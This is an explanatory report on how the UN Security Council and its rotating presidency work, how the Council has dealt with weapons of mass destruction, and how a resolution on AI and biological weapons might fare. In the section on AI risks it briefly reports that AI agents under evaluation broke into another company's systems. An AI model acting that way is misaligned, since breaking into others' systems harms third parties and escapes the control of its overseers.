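# The UN Security Council, AI Risk and the Rotating Presidency

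## How the Security Council and its presidency work

On 23 September 2026, the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of their technology, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting because France held the Council's presidency that month. The country holding the presidency has called every formal Council meeting on AI since the first, in July 2023.

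The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives the Security Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security". States that join the UN agree to carry out the Council's decisions, which is the main reason to take a problem like AI there. Whether the Council decides anything depends first on who sits on it and how they vote.

### Members and votes

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5) are permanent. The General Assembly, in which all UN member states have a seat, elects the other ten (the E10) for non-renewable two-year terms.

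Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each Council member has one vote, and a decision needs nine votes in favor. On "procedural matters", any nine are enough, and a permanent member's vote counts the same as any other. On "all other matters", the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This requirement gives the permanent members their veto, although the word "veto" does not appear in the Charter.

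The Council has long treated a permanent member's abstention, or even its absence, as concurrence, although the phrase read literally would require all five permanent members to vote yes. In an extreme case, resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with only one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website where Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws update their book of that name.

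Because the Council needs nine votes to adopt a decision, the P5 can adopt nothing without at least four elected members, and any seven members can block a resolution by abstaining. On a procedural question, the E10 could in principle outvote all five permanent members.

This matters for AI because, under established Council practice, decisions to hold a meeting, add an agenda item or invite a speaker are procedural. A permanent member that thinks AI is outside the Council's remit therefore cannot veto a meeting about it. To block one, it has to persuade enough other members to withhold their votes.

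Few disputes get that far. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) counts only 32 procedural votes between 1989 and 2018. Seven of the last ten concerned an agenda item, and four of those seven concerned human rights in North Korea. The Handbook is the standard guide to how the Council works, and its publisher, Security Council Report, is a New York organisation that has followed the Council since 2005.

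A permanent member can also block a substantive resolution without casting a veto. Sponsors often drop a draft that they expect a permanent member to veto. Diplomats call this a "hidden" or "pocket" veto, and it is not counted in veto statistics. A permanent member may therefore have made its opposition plain on a subject even if no one has ever cast a veto on it.

### What a meeting can produce, and who may speak

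A Council meeting can end with a text or without one. In descending order of force, the main possibilities are:

| Product | Agreement needed | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Formal decision; can bind all UN members, depending on its wording |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Formal decision, weaker than a resolution; the president reads it out or issues it at a formal meeting |
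| Press statement | All fifteen members | Not a decision; the UN issues it as a press release |
| No product | None | The speeches remain, and in a formal public meeting a verbatim record of them |

Even a resolution is not binding in every part. States must comply with what the Council "decides", but when it "calls upon" them to do something, it is making a recommendation, according to Security Council Report.

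The table also shows that, oddly, the weaker texts need wider agreement. A resolution can pass despite six abstentions, or six votes against it from elected members, but any of the fifteen members can block a presidential statement by objecting. Elected members therefore have something close to a veto over statements, though they have none over resolutions. Occasionally a member lets a statement through and dissociates itself afterwards, which does not invalidate the text. Press statements need the same unanimity, and on sensitive subjects members may negotiate over one for weeks. So when a meeting produces only a press statement, or nothing, the outcome alone does not show whether one member or ten were unwilling to go further.

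The format of a meeting determines who can speak. In a briefing, a UN official or an invited outsider gives a presentation and Council members respond. In a debate, Council members speak, along with any directly involved party that asks to take part. In an open debate, other UN members can also speak, but they can't vote. Open debates have become more frequent, and most deal with a theme rather than a particular conflict. All three are formal meetings in the Council chamber.

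Two informal formats are often used for new subjects. One is the Arria-formula meeting, named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who in March 1992 wanted his colleagues to hear a Bosnian Croat priest's eyewitness account of the war in Bosnia. The priest represented neither a state nor the UN, and no existing format would have let him brief the Council in private, so Arria invited the members to meet him over coffee in the delegates' lounge. Any Council member may now host such a meeting without the consent of the rest, and members may choose not to attend. It is not a meeting of the Council and cannot adopt anything, but it is a useful fallback. In March 2018, after a procedural vote blocked a Council briefing on human rights in Syria, members quickly organised an Arria-formula meeting.

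An informal interactive dialogue is more exclusive. The president convenes it in a private room, with all fifteen members present and no formal record. The Council first used the format in February 2009, when the African Union and the League of Arab States wanted to discuss the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Sudan's president, but some members would not accept a formal meeting.

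### What the president can do alone

The Council adopted its rules of procedure at its first meeting, in London on 17 January 1946, and still calls them provisional. Among the rules that make up the presidency, those on calling meetings, the agenda, the rotation and points of order read the same today as in the United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Security Council* (1946).

Under rule 18, each member holds the presidency for one calendar month, in the English alphabetical order of the members' names. France held it in September 2026 and Greece in October, as Aydogan (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency. A full round takes fifteen months. An elected member serves twenty-four months, so it can normally expect one turn and may get a second, depending on its place in the alphabetical order. When France and Germany coordinated their presidencies in March and April 2019,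 *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* pointed out that a joint presidency would have required the Council to suspend rule 18.

The president does some of the job alone. Rule 1 allows the president to call a meeting whenever he or she thinks it necessary, and no more than fourteen days may pass between meetings. Under rule 7, the Secretary-General draws up each meeting's provisional agenda and the president approves it. In practice, a division of the UN Secretariat draws it up.

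During a meeting, a member may raise a point of order, which is a complaint that the meeting is departing from correct procedure. Rule 30 requires the president to rule on it immediately. If a member challenges the ruling, the Council decides the matter at once, and the ruling stands unless the challenger gets nine votes to overrule it.

Rule 20 also lets the president decide whether to give up the chair while the Council discusses a question with which the president's own country is "directly connected". Russia kept the chair for the meetings on Ukraine in February 2022. The Procedure of the UN Security Council notes that the United Arab Emirates would have taken over if Russia had stepped aside. The United States, one of the two dominant countries in AI development, chaired a meeting on AI in 2024 through its secretary of state, Antony Blinken.

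The president's most useful instrument for a thematic meeting is the concept note, a short paper that gives the purpose of the meeting and the questions that speakers should address. It is not in the Council's rules, but *Which of the Council's Rules of Procedure have been implicitly modified* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) describes it as common practice for presidencies to circulate one several days ahead. The provisional agenda now usually goes out only the day before, so members have the president's account of the subject for some days before they see the formal agenda.

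Everything else takes the other members, or at least eight of them:

- **The agenda.** Rule 9 makes its adoption the first item of every meeting. Usually nobody objects and the Council does not vote. If somebody does object and the members cannot settle it among themselves, nine votes decide.
- **The speakers.** Rule 39 gives the Council, and not its president, the right to invite UN officials or "other persons, whom it considers competent". Company heads come in under those words. The president proposes the names, but members can contest them, and did so over a briefer for a meeting on Ukraine between 2014 and 2018. States outside the Council likewise need its permission, under rule 37.
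- **The calendar and the products.** The president has to negotiate the month's programme with the other members, and cannot issue a statement on the Council's behalf without their agreement.

Under rule 2 the president "shall" call a meeting at the request of any member, so on paper a country that wants the Council to discuss AI need not wait for its month as president. In practice, presidents consult the other members before calling a meeting under rule 1, and Security Council Report observes that a president may decline to call a properly requested meeting if the members disagree about it. A country that waits for its presidency has much more control than rule 2 would give it, because it can choose the date, write the concept note and draw up the guest list.

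### Three meanings of "agenda"

Diplomats use the word "agenda" for three different things. People often credit a country with putting AI "on the Council's agenda", but the country fully deserves that credit in only one of the three senses.

The broadest is the list of matters of which the Council is "seized", the UN's term for having a matter formally before it. An item joins this list when the Council first adopts it at a formal meeting, and stays until the Council has finished with it. Some items have stayed for decades. In 2008 the Council agreed that an item would drop off the list after three years without discussion unless a member state asked to keep it.

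Then there is the agenda of a single meeting, the one that rule 7 and rule 9 deal with. It nowadays contains one item.

Finally, the programme of work is the calendar of the month's meetings. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* cautions that it is not a Council agenda "in the formal sense". Rule 7 restricts a meeting's agenda to matters that states or UN organs have formally communicated to the Council, together with unfinished and deferred business. Sievers and Daws conclude that practice has modified this rule, and that the large majority of items now reach the Council because its members have informally agreed on them in the monthly calendar. For a president that wants the Council to discuss AI, getting it into the calendar is therefore the main step.

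The Security Council has not created an agenda item named "artificial intelligence". When the Republic of Korea planned an open debate on AI for September 2025, it used the existing item "Maintenance of international peace and security", according to Security Council Report. France used the same item a year later, according to a photograph caption in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The item's title restates the Council's mandate, so it can cover almost any theme.

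The likely reasons are procedural. A new item on AI would need the members' approval, so any sceptic could object and force a vote. Once adopted, it would also stay on the list of matters before the Council, as if AI were now regular business. The umbrella item is already on that list, and the United Nations' *Agenda* (2011) explains that the Council can bring an item back with sub-items attached. A government that doubts whether AI belongs in the Council can attend a meeting under the umbrella item and concede very little.

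This arrangement makes it harder to keep the Council's attention on AI. Peacekeeping missions and sanctions return to the calendar more or less automatically, because mandates expire and reports fall due, and the Secretariat enters those dates months ahead. AI meetings have no such dates, so they happen only when a member wants one, and so far that member has been the president.

### Which AI risks are meant

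A title this broad also does not specify which danger the members are meeting to discuss. Governments in the Council use "AI risk" to refer to at least three different problems.

Military use of AI is the closest to the Council's traditional work. Armed forces use AI in weapons, in selecting targets or in deciding when to fire.

Misuse by states or armed groups is a wider category, since it includes systems that their makers built for peaceful purposes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that Amodei gave the Council the example of a bioterrorist who uses AI to make a weapon. The category also includes Altman's fear that one country might use the strongest models to impose its views on the rest.

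Loss of human control means that an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it, and they cannot reliably stop it. Delangue could speak from experience about a version of this, because AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

The Council could name and put pressure on the government or group behind military use or misuse of AI, but loss of control may have no culprit, only a developer that made a mistake and a government with jurisdiction over it.

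## The Council's powers and their use on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and it has no article on dangerous technologies. The Security Council's powers over them come from a few general articles on armaments, investigations, threats and sanctions. The Council has tried most of these powers on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the results are the best available guide to what it could do about AI.

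### Article 26 and the Baruch Plan

Article 26 of the United Nations Charter makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for "a system for the regulation of armaments". The Military Staff Committee, made up of the P5's chiefs of staff, is supposed to help. The plans then go to all UN members, who can refuse them. On paper this is the Council's broadest power over weapons, because the Council can use it without a dispute or a threat.

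The Council has never submitted the plan for regulating armaments that Article 26 calls for. The permanent members' chiefs of staff, who make up the Military Staff Committee, disagreed in 1947 over the forces that members were to lend to the UN, and the committee has had little to do since. Article 11 lets the General Assembly recommend principles on disarmament, and most of the work moved there. In November 2008, Costa Rica used its Council presidency to hold an open debate on Article 26, chaired by its own president, Óscar Arias. The debate led to a presidential statement but not a plan.

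The first attempt to control nuclear weapons bypassed Article 26. On 24 January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the General Assembly's first resolution set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Council's members and Canada. The commission reported to the Security Council, and its job was to propose how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses and eliminate atomic weapons.

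On 14 June 1946 the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan. It drew on a study finished in March by a group under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company. They had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. The group proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step, beginning with the uranium mines. Countries could run only the harmless facilities, under licence. Any enrichment plant that inspectors found in national hands would then be a violation, and nobody would need to prove intent.

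Baruch added punishment for violators to the plan. He told the commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under the Charter, punishing a violator would be a substantive decision of the Council, so any of the P5 could veto action against itself or an ally. The countries most likely to build bombs were in that group, so the plan would have been unenforceable against them with the veto in place. Acheson nevertheless thought removing the veto was pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to choose between going to war and accepting the violation, whatever the voting rule.

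The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with the same steps in the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He rejected any change to the veto. The American plan looked bad from Moscow because the United States would have kept its bombs through a transition of unstated length, while foreign inspectors surveyed Soviet territory for an authority in which America's friends had the majority. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, and historians still argue over whether Stalin would have accepted any plan. Baruch would not bargain over the veto, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

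At the end of December 1946 the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could not impose the plan. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution that would have approved the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its own atomic bomb. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

### Article 34 and the Syrian chemical weapons inquiry

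Article 34 lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to one, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. The Council seldom cites the article when it sets up an inquiry, but its power to establish facts is well accepted. Difficulties arise after an inquiry identifies who was responsible.

The clearest case is Syria, where a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, in August 2013. UN inspectors confirmed the sarin but had no mandate to say who had used it. The United States and Russia negotiated a deal, and in resolution 2118 the Council required Syria to give up its chemical weapons. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. This was one of the Council's successes in disarmament, and it depended on the agreement between the United States and Russia.

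Chemical attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty banning chemical weapons, could establish whether such weapons had been used, but not by whom. In August 2015 the Council voted unanimously to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN, to identify those responsible.

In 2016 the investigators did as the Council had asked and attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and one mustard gas attack to the Islamic State group. Other members proposed sanctions in response, which Russia and China vetoed in February 2017. In October Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. Two days later, their report held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate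 in November, the second of which was a thirty-day stopgap drafted by Japan and supported by twelve of the fifteen members, and the inquiry closed.

A permanent member can end an inquiry even if it can't refute the findings. Russia objected to the investigators' methods, in particular that they had not visited Khan Shaykhun, but it had supported the inquiry in 2015, before the inquiry had made any findings against Russia's ally Syria.

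In June 2018 the members of the OPCW, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who carried out chemical attacks. It has since found Syrian forces responsible for several more, but the Council has still not imposed any punishment.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, but Article VI lets member states take complaints to the Security Council. Russia lodged one in 2022, accusing the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. UN officials told the Council that they knew of no such programmes and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained.

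### Article 39: finding a threat to the peace

Chapter VI of the UN Charter lets the Council investigate disputes and recommend ways to settle them. Chapter VII lets it impose binding measures, but under Article 39 it must first find that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study for the 2007 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Ahlström notes that lawyers accept that the Council has "considerable discretion" in deciding what counts as one. In practice, the Council can call a situation a threat if nine members agree and no permanent member vetoes the decision.

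The Council has declared weapons a threat to international peace several times. In January 1992, at its first meeting of heads of state and government, its members said in a presidential statement that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens international peace. The Council repeated this in June 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. But it did not invoke Chapter VII, and only called on the two countries to stop their weapons programmes. Both kept their arsenals. Finding a threat to the peace allows the Council to impose binding measures, but it still has to vote for them.

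The Council has made no such finding about AI, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) calls the meaning of Article 39 for AI "underdeveloped".

### Articles 41 and 42: sanctions, force and the referral model

Once the Council finds a threat, Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations. If these measures are inadequate, or would be, Article 42 lets it use armed force. The UN has no army, so in practice the Council authorises willing states to fight.

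The process that leads to sanctions over nuclear weapons usually begins outside the Council. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. If the inspectors find something that the state can't explain, they report it to the agency's director general, who takes it to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board, where no state has a veto, votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement and reports any violation to the Security Council, which decides how to respond. Under this referral model, inspectors make the technical finding before diplomats decide on the punishment, so the diplomats at least begin with an agreed set of measurements.

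North Korea was the first difficult case. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused them access to two further sites and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported it to the Council, which in resolution 825 only called on it to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The United States negotiated a freeze directly with North Korea the next year. When that deal collapsed, the Board referred North Korea again, in February 2003, and the Council took no action. The Council did not impose its first nuclear sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

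The sanctions became severe over the next eleven years, but North Korea tested five more nuclear weapons. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in May 2022, and in March 2024 a Russian veto ended the panel of experts that had monitored the existing ones. The inspectors' early warnings had been correct, but they were of little use once the P5 disagreed about how to respond.

In Iran's case, the Council acted before the country had built a weapon. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, after its undeclared enrichment work was exposed, and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December, with China and Russia voting in favour. The pressure helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Council lifted its sanctions.

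The deal addressed Baruch's problem, that a permanent member could use its veto to protect a violator. Under a procedure known as snapback, any party to the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach by Iran. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August 2025. The Republic of Korea, as president of the Council in September, had to put forward the draft that would have kept the sanctions off, and only four members voted for it. Russia and China maintain that the sanctions' return has no legal effect, which limits what snapback can achieve even when it works as written.

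The Council has never authorised force to stop a weapons programme. Its sanctions resolutions on North Korea and Iran refer specifically to Article 41, so that no government can read them as permission to attack. Iraq is the reason for this caution. After the 1991 Gulf War the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, and inspectors destroyed most of what there was. In 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom failed to get a new resolution and invaded anyway, claiming that earlier ones already authorised force. They found no stockpiles. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, again without the Council's authority.

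### Article 25 and duties for everyone

Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, which can add to their duties under a treaty. A state that leaves the NPT is no longer bound by it but remains a UN member, so the Council could still forbid North Korea to have nuclear weapons. North Korea ignored the order. The same resolutions also required every other state to stop trading the listed goods with it, and this had most of the practical effect.

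Article 25 refers to decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and one could read this as freeing states from any decision that exceeds the Council's powers. Ahlström explains that some international lawyers reject that reading because it would let each government judge for itself which decisions to obey.

According to Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, even the Council's more adventurous measures of the 1990s, such as war crimes tribunals and the administration of territories, responded to a particular conflict in a particular place. By contrast, Resolution 1373 requires all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It also set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee to receive reports.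 Musmeci (2023), in *Taking stock*, points out that the resolution remains in force.

Lawyers call a Security Council resolution legislative when it binds all states to general duties of indefinite length that are not tied to one conflict. Smit Duijzentkunst (2008), in *Interpretation of legislative Security Council resolutions*, puts resolutions 1373 and 1540 in this class because their duties have no limit in space or time. A resolution that set general rules on AI for all states would also be legislative.

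### What resolution 1540 requires

The treaties on weapons of mass destruction mainly govern how states deal with one another. They were of little use against terrorist groups or private traffickers such as Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network, exposed in 2003, sold nuclear technology to several governments. Amending the treaties would have taken years. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) cites speed as an advantage of going through the Council.

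The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) opens by stating that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". It names no country. It then invokes Chapter VII and puts three main duties on all states:

- They must not support non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, transport or use such weapons.
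- They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, or from helping or financing them.
- They must control the weapons and "related materials" at home. This means accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and controlling exports, with penalties for violations.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition therefore applies to smugglers who want money as well as to terrorists. "Related materials" include equipment and technology covered by relevant treaties and export control arrangements or included on national control lists.

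The resolution does not specify which treaties or whose lists it means. Ahlström complains that its definitions may raise more questions than they answer, and that it requires states to adopt "appropriate" and "effective" laws without giving criteria for either word. The vagueness was politically useful because it left each government to write its own law.

A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors the resolution's implementation. States were to send it a first report within six months. The committee has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone, and the resolution contains no sanctions for states that fail to comply. Germany's representative said after the vote that any enforcement would need a further Council decision (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004). The committee's original mandate was for two years, and the Council has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2032.

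### How the Council negotiated it

President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. A US draft then circulated among the P5 for months before the elected members saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The draft became narrower as the P5 negotiated. The United States had wanted authority to stop and seize weapons shipments at sea. In 2002 the North Korean ship *So San* had been caught carrying missiles to Yemen, but international law gave no grounds to keep them. Ahlström reports that the other members did not accept the US proposal, and the final text calls only for cooperation, within existing law, against trafficking.

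When the draft reached the rest of the UN, many governments resented having been left out. Some of them requested an open debate, which the Council held on 22 April 2004. Most speakers agreed with the aim, but most also had reservations about the Council making general law to achieve it. The sponsors revised the text three times. They added a paragraph protecting the existing treaties and, at Pakistan's request, grouped the binding paragraphs together to distinguish them clearly from the recommendations.

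On 28 April, while Germany held the presidency, all fifteen members voted in favour. The sponsors were France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which did not sponsor the text, insisted on developing countries' right to use and share dual-use technology for peaceful purposes.

### Was the Council making law?

Pakistan voted for the resolution, but its ambassador argued in the same speech that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" because its fifteen members do not represent the UN's membership. He added that the Council could never enforce disarmament duties against the five members that have nuclear weapons and a veto. He wanted states to negotiate a treaty that would relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities". Algeria also stressed that the Council was acting "on an exceptional basis", and Brazil saw no need to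 put the whole text under Chapter VII.

Other objections concerned the Charter and national constitutions. Article 26 lets the Council submit plans on armaments for states to consider, and some lawyers infer that the Council may not impose general rules on weapons by other means. Several governments complained that their parliaments would have to pass laws to meet an international duty those parliaments had never voted on. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, lists Algeria, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Nepal, Pakistan, the Republic of Korea and Switzerland among the objectors.

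The sponsors disagreed about whether they were legislating. Spain's ambassador said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and welcomed the consensus for that reason. The United Kingdom, according to Wang, denied that this was legislation. But the sponsors all argued that the Council had to act because no treaty covered the danger and no other body could act quickly.

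Ahlström gives the better legal reply. Article 39 does not require a threat to be specific to one place; that idea comes from the Council's past practice. The measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. He therefore finds nothing in the Charter that makes the resolution plainly illegal, but leaves open whether legislating in this way is effective or legitimate. Wang is much more hostile to the idea of a legislative power and regards the resolution as a misuse of the Council's powers, but still concludes that it binds states.

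So the lawyers disagree less about legality than the rhetoric suggests. The political objection has had more effect. Wang finds that the Council has largely avoided such resolutions over the past decade, partly because of its experience with Resolution 1540.

### Whether states complied

Only 59 of the 191 UN members met the first reporting deadline, in October 2004. By April 2006, 129 had reported. Most of the states that had not were developing countries, over half of them in Africa. They often had few of the materials in question and little money for border controls.

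The reports that did arrive were uneven. Some governments cited only their existing export laws or treaty memberships, and the committee replied that these did not cover non-state actors. Of the 129 states, 80 had some export controls on relevant goods and 69 had penalties for breaking them. Only 38 controlled "intangible" transfers, in which technology moves without goods crossing a border. In a summary of his study, Ahlström judged that the resolution had had "little impact on national legislation and practices".

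That was after less than three years, and the figures have since improved. The United Nations recorded that 185 states had filed a first report by August 2025 and eight had not. By that November, it had counted 48 voluntary action plans from 39 states.

A first report shows only that a government has replied to the committee. The committee's own checklist is a more demanding test. According to Wang, it counted 64,076 possible measures across all states in 2016, which works out at 332 per country. As of 2022, the committee had recorded 61% of the possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and 50% for biological weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022), the small secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention. These are mostly laws and rules on paper. Nobody has shown how many trafficking attempts they stopped, and doing so would be hard.

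The committee has had unfilled posts. The United States, as Council president for March 2026, had to deliver the committee's annual briefing that month because the Council had not yet appointed the year's committee chairs. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office, adds that the committee's group of experts had vacancies. All Council members nevertheless called the resolution a continuing pillar of non-proliferation, and the committee is preparing a full review for 2027.

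### A hypothetical resolution on AI and biological weapons

In a hypothetical example, a Council member proposes a resolution, modelled on 1540, that obliges all states to stop non-state actors from using AI to make biological weapons. Dario Amodei described this danger to the Council in September 2026.

The sponsor would first have to say what the new text adds to Resolution 1540, which already requires states to prohibit any non-state actor from developing a biological weapon, whatever tools it uses. That includes a person who does so with a chatbot's help. An AI model might also count as "related material" if a government put it on its national control list. The resolution leaves a gap earlier in the process, with the companies that build and distribute systems able to give such help.

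| Element | Resolution 1540 | Hypothetical AI resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Non-state actors' use of AI to develop biological weapons |
| Support | States give none to non-state actors seeking these weapons | The same, including access to AI models and computing power |
| Criminal law | States prohibit making, acquiring, trafficking and assisting | States also prohibit knowingly supplying AI for the purpose |
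| Domestic controls | States account for materials, guard them and control exports | Developers test models for dangerous biological abilities, guard the model files and check certain customers |
| Reporting | First report to a committee within six months | The same, with a summary of the developers' test results |
| Limits | Existing treaties and peaceful uses stay intact | The same, with protection for medical and biological research |

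The threat finding would probably be the easiest part. The Council has already declared that the spread of biological weapons threatens peace, so it would only need to add that AI can make them easier to obtain. A skeptical member could demand evidence for this, and the Council has no scientific body of its own to provide it.

Adoption would require nine votes and no veto. France and the United Kingdom are plausible sponsors, and neither has cast a veto since 1989. The other three permanent members are harder to predict, so the following is a guess based on their past positions.

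The United States proposed resolution 1540 and might well support the criminal-law duties. But in September 2025 it told the Council that it rejects centralised control of AI by international bodies. Mandatory tests for developers would also fall mainly on American companies, so the paragraph requiring them is the most likely to draw a US veto. China would probably resist anything resembling an export control on AI, because of its position in 2004 and because American export controls on advanced chips target China. Given its complaint of 2022, Russia might insist that the text also cover government laboratories, which the United States would be very unlikely to accept.

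The elected members could also block the text, since seven abstentions are enough. Some would object again to the Council making law, and others would worry about losing access to useful technology.

If any resolution passed, its sponsors would probably have changed the wording of the duties on developers from "decides" to "calls upon". States would have to punish people who use AI to make a biological weapon, but the Council would only recommend that states regulate AI companies. This would have some value, but it would add little to resolution 1540.

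### Where AI breaks the model

Even with every duty intact, four features of AI would make this resolution harder to carry out than the original.

Resolution 1540 distinguishes actors with a state's lawful authority from those without it. Companies, which are non-state actors in the ordinary sense, build the most capable AI systems, usually legally and for general purposes. A model that helps to design vaccines may also help to design a pathogen. The state would therefore have to regulate a lawful business based on what an unknown customer might do, and the company would know far more about the product than the regulator.

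Accounting and border controls suit scarce, heavy materials such as plutonium, which an inspector can weigh to check whether any is missing. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that can be copied while the original stays in place, and once a developer publishes it for download, no government can recall it. The nearest equivalent is export controls on intangible transfers, which were among the controls that states reported least often in 2006. According to UNODA, officials and companies at a forum in Manila in March 2026 discussed much the same problem: AI and biotechnology cross borders by intangible as well as tangible means, and licensing procedures alone are no longer enough to judge whether a system of controls works.

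The IAEA and the OPCW can check at least part of what governments report in the nuclear and chemical fields, but no international body has a comparable right to enter an AI company and examine its models. The hypothetical resolution would combine AI with the biological field, which also has no inspectors and has the lowest score on the committee's checklist. The committee would have to rely on governments, which would rely on the developers' own tests. There would also be no equivalent of the IAEA's Board to establish a violation before the Council argued about it.

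The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both hold vetoes. If one of these developers ignored the rules and its government did nothing, enforcing the resolution would take a further Council decision, which that government could veto. Snapback avoided this problem for Iran because all five permanent members agreed in advance that none of them could veto the return of sanctions, and the sanctions concerned another country's programme. For AI, the United States and China would have to accept the same arrangement for their own companies, which is close to what Baruch asked of the Soviet Union in 1946.

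## How the Council has handled cyber attacks, outer space and climate

Since 2000, some governments have brought HIV/AIDS, climate change, cyber attacks and weapons in outer space to the Security Council while others insisted that these subjects belonged elsewhere, as has also happened with AI. The Council passed a resolution on HIV/AIDS within about six months of first discussing it. Its debates on cyber attacks have ended without a text, and Russia vetoed the main draft resolutions on outer space and climate change.

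### Cyber attacks

In 1998 Russia raised the security of information networks in the UN General Assembly. From 2004 the Assembly gave the subject to a series of small groups of government experts, who drew up eleven voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid. In 2019 a working group open to all UN members took up the same questions. Anyone who wanted the Security Council to discuss cyber attacks therefore had to explain what the Council would add to this work.

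Some members avoided the problem by holding Arria-formula meetings, which the others cannot block. Senegal, then Council president, and Spain hosted the first one devoted to cybersecurity in November 2016. Ukraine, Estonia and Indonesia later organised their own. By the time Security Council Report published *Cybersecurity* (2021), elected members had hosted every informal meeting on information technology and security except China's May 2021 meeting on emerging technologies.

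Estonia did the most to get cybersecurity its own debate in the Council. Cyber attacks had hit its government, banks and newspapers in 2007, and it made cybersecurity a priority in its campaign for a Council seat in 2020–2021. The presidency happened to fall to Estonia twice during that term. In May 2020 it hosted an online Arria-formula meeting that lasted nearly five hours (Pytlak, 2020, *UN Security Council meeting highlights the cyber peace and security challenges*), and in June 2021 it held the Council's first open debate on cybersecurity.

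Russia already had a reason to be wary, because in March 2020 Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States had used a closed Council meeting to raise a large cyber attack on Georgia. They did so under "any other business", a slot for matters not on the calendar. Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity* (2024) recounts that the three then told the media that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied it and said there was no evidence.

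Kaja Kallas, then Estonia's prime minister, chaired the Council's debate on cyberspace on 29 June 2021. It was held by video because of the pandemic, and states outside the Council could only send written statements. Estonia's concept note, *Maintaining international peace and security in cyberspace* (UN Security Council, 2021), listed seven questions. Most were about the threats or about compliance with rules that the General Assembly's groups had already agreed. Only the last was about the point where the Council's own powers begin, which is how to respond to a cyber incident that might lead to international conflict.

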